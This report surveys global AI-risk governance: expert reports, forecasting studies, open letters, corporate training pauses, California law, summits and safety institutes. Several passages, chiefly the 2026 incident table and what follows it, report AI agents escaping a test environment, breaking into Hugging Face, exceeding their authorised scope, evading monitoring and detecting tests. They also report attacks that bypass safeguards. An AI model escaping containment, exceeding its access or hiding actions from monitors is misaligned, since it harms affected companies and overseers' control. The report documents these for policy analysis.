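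Governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, but they do not approve the International AI Safety Report this way. The climate procedure is slower, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it harder to dispute later. Bengio and colleagues state that their AI report does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government, and they recommend no particular policy. They list China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated advisers to the 2026 edition, although several American companies reviewed it.

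The 2026 authors agree on a lot. AI has kept improving, especially at mathematics and programming, but still fails at some simple tasks. Criminals and groups linked to governments use it in cyberattacks. Safety tests have become less reliable because models more often detect that they are being tested, and users can still get around safeguards.

The report's conclusions about what will happen next are less certain. It leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and how far the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials still stops people from making biological weapons. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will replace those that AI takes over. For progress up to 2030, the report presents four scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster improvement, instead of a single forecast. The first edition, published in January 2025, reported that some experts considered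 loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

The writers and advisers include well-known sceptics, such as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who argue that AI is a normal technology that will take decades to transform society. Their involvement makes the points of agreement more impressive and helps explain why the writers describe the dispute about catastrophe without settling it.

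Even when authors agree, other people may not listen. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that organisers of the February 2025 summit relegated discussion of the first edition to a back room, and that delegates heard in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of what safety researchers should work on. To produce the first version, eight planners wrote a draft based on existing research agendas, more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it in Singapore in April 2025, and the planners revised it several times. They left out policy and concentrated on technical work that rivals would benefit from sharing, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety.

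A second meeting in May 2026 led to an updated version, with contributors from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports a high level of agreement among its contributors. It puts more emphasis on helping society cope with failures, because misuse and accidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also lists defining clear, usable red lines for loss of control as research still to be done, more than two years after the Beijing meeting.

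They also conclude that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods won't help enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. This suggests that scientific agreement alone may not be enough.

### What happened when researchers measured beliefs

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has asked people for probabilities before and after they argued. This is better evidence than joint statements, which don't record what the signatories thought before they met.

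Its first study was a tournament with 169 participants, held from June to October 2022 (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023, *Forecasting Existential Risks*). Eighty were experts on AI or on other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 were "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with people from their own group, and then worked in mixed teams. They could win prizes for accurate short-term forecasts, for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say.

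The gap between AI experts and superforecasters hardly closed during the discussion. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, their estimates were 12% and 2.1%.

Perhaps the participants had too many other risks to discuss. In spring 2023 the institute therefore ran the adversarial collaboration on AI alone, in which 11 worried experts and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, worked together for eight weeks. The institute paid them to read each other's arguments and to look for questions whose answers would change their minds. These were the median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100:

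| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The worried group's median fell by five percentage points, but each group had only 11 people, so one or two people changing their answers could move the median. The organisers concluded that neither side had moved substantially towards the other.

The question that best explained the disagreement was whether, by 2030, an independent group of testers would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants said how much each possible answer would change their estimates. On average, they expected the answer to close the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

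The deeper disagreement was about where to start, and each side thought the other had the burden of proof. The sceptics started from the fact that humans are numerous, widespread and hard to wipe out, and wanted strong evidence before believing that a new technology could do it this century. The worried experts started from the prospect of machines much more capable than people, and thought it quite likely that some would have goals that conflicted with ours.

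The two groups were much closer on what might happen over the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, compared with 40% for the median worried participant. The sceptics also thought AI could turn out badly, but they expected large changes to take longer and to leave people more time to respond.

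These results are old, and AI has since advanced faster than most participants expected. In 2025, the institute checked some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Experts had given an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters a 2.3% chance, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then. AI did so in July 2025. This is some evidence against the superforecasters' view that change would be slow, but participants who had made more accurate short-term forecasts did not have clearly different views about extinction.

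In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, if this happens before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute thinks recent test results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Because this was a survey, it provides little evidence about the effect of discussion, and people who agree on when AI will become so capable may still disagree about how dangerous it will be.

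### Who comes to the meetings

The simplest explanation for the contrast between the joint statements and the forecasting studies is that the people who sign statements mostly agreed beforehand. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, one purpose of the first IDAIS dialogue was to prevent outcomes as bad as human extinction. A scientist who thought such outcomes absurd would have had little reason to go. Six of the eight people who planned the first Singapore Consensus had also signed IDAIS statements, so the Consensus and those statements are not independent signs of agreement.

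Surveys beyond these circles find worry, but nothing close to unanimity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading conferences or journals about the chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something equally bad. The median answer was 5%, but more than a third of respondents gave at least 10%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, 78% of whom thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

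If 78% of all experts thought so, the chance that 19 picked at random would all agree would be less than 1%. The 19 Oxford signatories all endorsed something stronger, so their agreement needs explaining. Either the organisers invited people who already agreed, the participants persuaded each other, or those who disagreed didn't sign. The organisers have not published any before-and-after estimates that would show how much the participants persuaded each other.

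In Field's survey, only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Explaining the arguments to these experts might change more minds than another debate between people who already know the arguments, as most participants in the adversarial collaboration did. But the experts' lack of worry could also be why they know less, since people who find a subject far-fetched tend not to read about it.

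Alarming events don't guarantee agreement on whether AI threatens humanity either. In October 2026, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined about 400 scientists in an open letter on containing advanced AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not sign. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports his view that the year's security incidents mainly reflected engineering failures.

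Dialogues can still be useful when the scientists who join them are already worried about AI. Pugwash also attracted scientists who wanted to reduce the danger of war, and it still helped people from rival countries understand each other. A Chinese scientist who is already worried about AI may not know which safeguards American colleagues consider practical, or whether they would support the same rules for their own companies. The IDAIS statements are good evidence that worried scientists in the two countries can agree on such things, but poor evidence that discussion makes sceptics worry.

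### Agreeing on precautions without agreeing on odds

People can agree on a way to prevent a disaster even if they disagree about its probability. Suppose a precaution would prevent one in ten AI catastrophes, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%, like the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, should expect the precaution to save 960,000 lives. Somebody who puts it at 20% should expect it to save 160 million. Both should support the precaution if it costs little, as reporting incidents or screening DNA orders does. If the precaution were a long pause that led to 10 million deaths by delaying new medicines, only the second person should support it.

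In practice, the sceptic may also doubt that the precaution would work, which would make the range of agreement narrower than this. But the calculation fits the pattern of the statements. The most like-minded group, which met in Beijing, asked for market access to depend on compliance with global safety standards. In Singapore, more than 100 people with more varied views agreed on research priorities, which don't threaten any company's business. The International AI Safety Report, whose writers include outright sceptics, recommended no policies.

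Precautions that require little sacrifice are worth having, but a developer that slows down in a race gives up a lot. The worried participants' final estimate of the danger was 167 times the sceptics'. In the earlier example of two developers, one that thought the danger 167 times smaller would expect to lose only 0.012 points by racing, instead of 2. That developer would still race whatever its rival promised, even if it supported every item in the Singapore Consensus.

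## What have open letters and talks with lawmakers changed?

Between March 2023 and September 2026, people worried about AI published six prominent appeals to slow or limit its development. By early December 2026 none had been fully met, but several companies had paused training or delayed a model, and California had passed a law on frontier AI. It is harder to say whether the appeals had much to do with either.

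### What the six appeals asked for

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter in March 2023 wanted every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The request was narrower than many critics assumed. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) explains that it covered neither AI research as a whole nor products already on sale. The first 1,100 signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of the AI company Stability AI, according to *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023). More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

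No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the open letter. Musk was setting up a new AI company, xAI, which he announced that July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so a six-month pause might have disrupted its work fairly little, but he did not promise one.

The organisers still claimed some success. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) lists what had happened since the letter: the European Union strengthened its draft AI law, Congress held hearings, the White House called emergency meetings, and polls found widespread worry. But ChatGPT had already become a sensation and OpenAI had released GPT-4 before any of this happened, and the EU had been working on its law since 2021. The letter was one of many reasons for politicians to pay attention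 to AI that spring.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the timing was wrong. He says researchers could not have used the extra time well in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. That is a reasonable point about technical research, but governments could have used six months to write rules, whatever the models could do.

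In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The company heads could sign easily because it committed them to no specific action, which also makes it impossible to judge whether anyone complied. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said at once that his government was looking at it very carefully, and a week later he announced the first AI summit. But Sunak had met the same three company heads the week before the statement came out, so he had probably heard the warning already.

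In the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI and ways to enforce them. The journalist Maria Ressa announced the call at the United Nations. According to Communications of the ACM, Anthony Aguirre said it represented "a very strong consensus". The consensus was only that red lines should exist, because the call left governments to choose them. Less than a month before the deadline, governments had not reached such an agreement.

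The following month, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further. It called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Over 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The signers were more politically diverse than those of any other appeal. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and no major government has adopted the ban.

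On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI developers published the next appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. They wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

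On 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI companies had to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He had changed his mind because AI was helping to build its own successors, and because of what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

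Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to the Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), Altman promised that OpenAI, too, would admit evaluators, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

Eleven weeks later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, as an Axios column reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) points out. The first step had gone furthest. Amodei says in his follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that companies have not granted the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

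### The incidents came first

The dates and the companies' explanations suggest that something other than the last two appeals prompted the pauses of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs | — |
| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | — |
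| By 30 July | Altman says OpenAI has paused model training | The Hugging Face break-in |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in frontier training and moves resources to safety | An unreleased model's escape from its test environment |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it paused some riskier training for several weeks | Better security and alignment |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | — |
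| 15 September | Mark Zuckerberg says Meta delayed a Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| 30 November | Anthropic says it has moved the start of its next big training run from November to January | Better protection of model weights, and better alignment |

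Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. The two OpenAI entries for July and August may describe the same pause.

OpenAI's explanations for its slowdowns all concern its own models. Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to stop training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also ties the August announcement to a model's escape. In September, OpenAI stopped training for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of failed internal tests.

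Meta's delay is even harder to attribute to an appeal. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Altman was also considering a wider slowdown before Amodei's essay came out. The day before, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had told staff about a possible voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui links this to the security incidents, as well as to employees' resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers, which are a kind of appeal. By then, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

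Anthropic's delay in November is the exception, because Amodei says that no safety incident caused it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But he wrote the appeal himself, so the essay and the delay show that he had become more worried, not that an appeal persuaded him. Anthropic had also held back a model before either of the year's appeals, keeping Mythos from general release between February and June.

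A comparison with 2023 also suggests that incidents influenced developers' decisions. That year, more than 30,000 people asked for a pause, and no leading laboratory announced one. In 2026, after AI agents had broken into real companies, about 1,300 people asked for much less, and OpenAI had already stopped training or was about to. However, the 2026 signatories worked for the developers, which gave their employers more reason to listen, so the different response can't be attributed to the incidents alone.

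The incident did not by itself require a pause, since OpenAI could have fixed its test environment and continued training. Years of warnings about loss of control may have made a pause seem the normal response, and they certainly gave managers a way to understand what they were seeing. That influence is plausible but very difficult to test, because staff at every laboratory had heard the warnings, which leaves no comparison group.

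The influence of the employees' letter is easier to trace. Amodei borrowed its phrase "pacing the frontier" in an essay that linked to the letter. Within hours, Altman copied the essay's promise about evaluators, and the accord that companies signed at the White House later that month included similar steps. In October, after a pilot review, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

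So Amodei's essay probably helped outside evaluators get admitted sooner. Even this effect may be small, since METR had already investigated the July attack and the idea was not new to OpenAI. Admitting evaluators also changes who can watch the training without slowing it down.

### How much time the delays bought

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying pre-training of its next AI model by at least six weeks, and will wait beyond January if its safeguards are not good enough by then. Smaller experiments continue in the meantime.

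Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. To that end, Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, gaining one year would take 26 waits of 14 days, or four to six of the longer ones. The true delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

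Outsiders cannot easily confirm any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before the announcement, and it released new products in both September and November. The post does accept that something changed, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the disclosure is better verification than an essay, though an unusual kind.

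By early December the companies had not announced any agreement on pace. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that the September pause did real competitive harm. Players in an assurance game have the same complaint, because each is willing to cooperate only if confident that the others will too.

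They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei wants waiting periods. Altman and Brockman want capability thresholds that a developer may cross only after showing that its safeguards are sufficient, and they propose to measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Either approach might work, but rivals have to agree on one. They may also need the government's permission, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". He still urges companies to set voluntary standards while they wait for laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies set dates for auditors and internal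 controls when they met American officials on 3 December, but it mentions no limit on speed.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, regards Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and start-ups cannot. The objection has some force for a start-up close to the frontier, but less for the small custom models that Sacks says he is worried about, because Amodei would apply his principles only to companies with models at or near the frontier.

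### From a veto to a law in California

California offers a better test of whether expert advice can become law. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill backed by the Center for AI Safety's political arm. It covered models that took enormous computing power and more than $100 million to train. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

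The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, and might therefore miss smaller ones used in riskier ways. He also asked for advice from a group of experts whose three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill.

The group published its report in June 2025. It took no side on particular legislation, but recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, outsiders assess the risks, the law protect whistleblowers, and reports of incidents be collected. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, drawing on these recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

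| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Model with an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm | No release | No ban, but the developer must publish its assessment |
| Means of shutting a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year | Dropped |
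| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, more for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

This is the clearest case of advice about frontier AI becoming law. The governor rejected the first bill but signed the second after hearing from experts he had chosen, and the law resembles their report. One of the group's leaders had criticized SB 1047, which probably helped because it made the group harder to dismiss as supporters of that bill.

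But legislators did not follow the experts' advice on outside assessment. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, and they removed that requirement. Most of what remained resembled what the leading companies already said they did, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Wiener might have got a similar bill passed without the experts by asking for less. Their report made it easier for Newsom to agree, but it probably also helped limit what the bill required.

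The incidents of 2026 exposed a gap in SB 53, which treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company may have had no duty to report the break-in under that provision. Another provision covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Companies can also comply only formally. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as its real policy.

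The law nearly had no effect, because in 2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years. State legislators and attorneys general from both parties wrote letters of protest, Amodei publicly opposed the idea, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Several senators had their own objections, such as the threat to state laws that protect children and musicians. Still, such a lopsided vote after months of lobbying by technology companies suggests that letters can work when the writers are people whose cooperation politicians need and are asking them only to leave things as they are.

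### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

Lawmakers may never read an open letter. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, instead asks to meet them and explains the risk of extinction in person. By its own account, it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians by May 2025, and more than one in three of them later supported its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI. In December 2025 it counted over 100 supporters. It also says most of the lawmakers it met had known little about the subject.

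If these figures are right, the briefings are good at getting decision-makers to hear a warning and at least say they share it. Most open letters cannot show the same result. A hundred supporters is about 7% of the members of both houses. However, lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who decline, and a backbencher risks very little by signing a statement. By the autumn of 2026, the support had not produced a British law on frontier AI. It may have contributed to Andy Burnham's call for international safeguards, but the year's incidents are at least as good an explanation.

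ControlAI published these numbers to show that its method works. A stronger test would be to pick at random which lawmakers to approach first, then compare their votes or questions to ministers with those of lawmakers not yet approached. A charity giving 70 briefings could do this at almost no extra cost.

### What the public wants, and whether it matters

In polls, the public consistently agrees with the open letters. In April 2023, YouGov found that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause. A poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute for its October 2025 statement found that 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation.

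The letters did not necessarily cause these opinions. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year of the first two appeals, but 2023 was also ChatGPT's first full year. The share then stayed almost level, at 51% and 50%, through two more years of warnings, so the survey shows no sign that later appeals made the public more worried. However, the question covers jobs, privacy and much else besides catastrophe, so it could have missed a change in how many people fear a disaster.

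People can also tell a pollster they favour a pause without basing their vote on it. For years, hardly any Americans named AI when Gallup asked them for the country's most important problem. A politician therefore risks little by ignoring a majority like this one. That would change if voters began to blame somebody for an AI accident, much as fear of fallout forced politicians to deal with nuclear testing.

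Citizens' panels try to find out what people think after they have had time to learn about an issue. During Belgium's presidency of the EU in 2024, 60 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends with experts and drew up recommendations on AI. They wanted Europe to use AI and supervise it carefully, which is roughly what European politicians already said they wanted. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI law in March, before the panel finished, so the panel could not have shaped it.

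Anthropic went further in 2023. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. In tests, this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and was about as capable. Members of the public had directly changed how an AI system behaved, but Anthropic gave up almost nothing by letting them do so, and it did not ask them how fast it should build its next model.

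## What have AI summits and United Nations talks produced?

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023, and the United Nations opened its own talks in July 2026. About three times as many governments sign the summit declarations now as in 2023, but the declarations no longer mention catastrophe. The summits' most useful product is a group of government institutes that test AI models, although no declaration required any government to set one up.

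### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, which warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not. The signatories also said that many of the risks are "inherently international in nature", Computer Weekly reported. According to the UK government, participants considered misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability particularly urgent.

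Getting the United States and China to describe the danger in the same words was an achievement, but neither promised any specific action. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on plans to test models before release.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | What it says about extreme danger | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Catastrophic harm is possible | None of the governments that attended |
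| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU | Governments should define when risks become severe | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | Nothing specific | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and international bodies, including the United States, China and Britain | Nothing specific | No leading AI power |

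The Seoul ministers made the most specific plan, which was to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, for example because it could help someone make biological weapons or could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit nine months later. Companies also made promises at Seoul, but governments arrived in Paris without shared thresholds, and the Paris statement didn't set any.

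The two governments that refused to sign in Paris had nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

Both signed the declaration in New Delhi. But that same week Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI, so the United States probably gave up nothing by signing.

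### Why the agenda widened

The French organisers thought earlier summits had focused too much on extreme risks. They added jobs, the environment and AI that serves the public interest to the agenda, and invited more countries. India's organisers wanted to discuss how poorer countries could get access to AI and use it for development. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported them. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*, he told the New Delhi summit that "a handful of countries" could not decide the future of AI, and that meeting in India brought the discussion closer to the realities of much of the world.

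The hosts had commercial reasons too. President Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, which would have been awkward at a meeting about whether AI might cause human extinction.

The change of president explains the American shift away from catastrophic risk better than the wider agenda does. Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit and had already revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. His government would probably have refused to sign a second Bletchley Declaration. A narrower agenda might have kept Britain's signature and would have brought the International AI Safety Report more attention, but it could not have restored the agreement of 2023.

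Extreme risk was still discussed, but it was a minor topic. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) covers a session in New Delhi at which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and an early investor in Anthropic, called for a slowdown. He said investors could no longer restrain the leading companies, which could easily replace anyone who withdrew their money. The ministers on the panel talked mainly about testing, standards and institutions. The next summit will be in Switzerland in 2027.

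### The institutes that test models

Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute a week before the Bletchley summit, and the American government announced its own during the summit. Britain already had a taskforce doing similar work and would probably have set up an institute without the summit. The summits did more to persuade other governments to set up their own. In November 2024, institutes or equivalent offices from nine countries and the EU formed an international network that did not include China.

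The network's members have run at least three joint exercises:

- In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, for whether it made things up, and for its performance in several languages.
- In early 2025, members tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English.
- In mid-2025, they tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

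These exercises were mainly practice in testing. The first two used models whose weights anyone could already download, so the testers' findings could not have prevented their release. The main benefit of the exercises was to show institutes how small differences in method change the results. Governments would need to know this before they could trust each other's tests in an agreement.

The American and British institutes went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published their findings once both models were available. Developers choose whether to give the institutes this access. The American institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and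 colleagues, 2026).

A month later President Trump signed an order that asks developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. It rules out mandatory licensing. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and requires them only to consult the institute's parent body. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't mention testing, and that nobody has explained how it fits with the institute's agreements.

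Findings from the institutes have changed products. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a computer on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could, about half the time, take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to fixes. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards because of an attack that government testers discovered.

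This is better evidence than any declaration, because a particular finding led to a particular change, and the American institute's published account matched the companies'. OpenAI might have found the flaws itself eventually, but an attacker might have found them first. However, the companies repaired their models' defences easily. Neither company said that an institute's finding had made it delay or abandon a model, which is the restraint needed if a danger has no quick fix.

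Governments have also dropped the word "safety" from the names of the British and American institutes and the international network. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that December.

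Britain's institute changed less than its new name suggests. It dropped its work on bias and free speech but kept working on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so its remit is, if anything, closer to catastrophic risk than before. The American government also told its centre to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but added the tasks of assessing foreign AI and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies. The last task will make it harder for the centre to persuade China that its results are neutral.

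### A scientific panel for every government

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. Newsday reported that the United States objected strongly.

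The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, the journalist who announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, co-chair the panel. Two members come from the United States and two from China, so scientists from both countries take part even though one of their governments voted against the panel. The panel's job is to report what the evidence shows and where scientists disagree, without recommending policies.

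Members published their first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They warn that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They know of no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and they say that developers largely decide what testing data governments see. Bengio said at the report's launch that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026).

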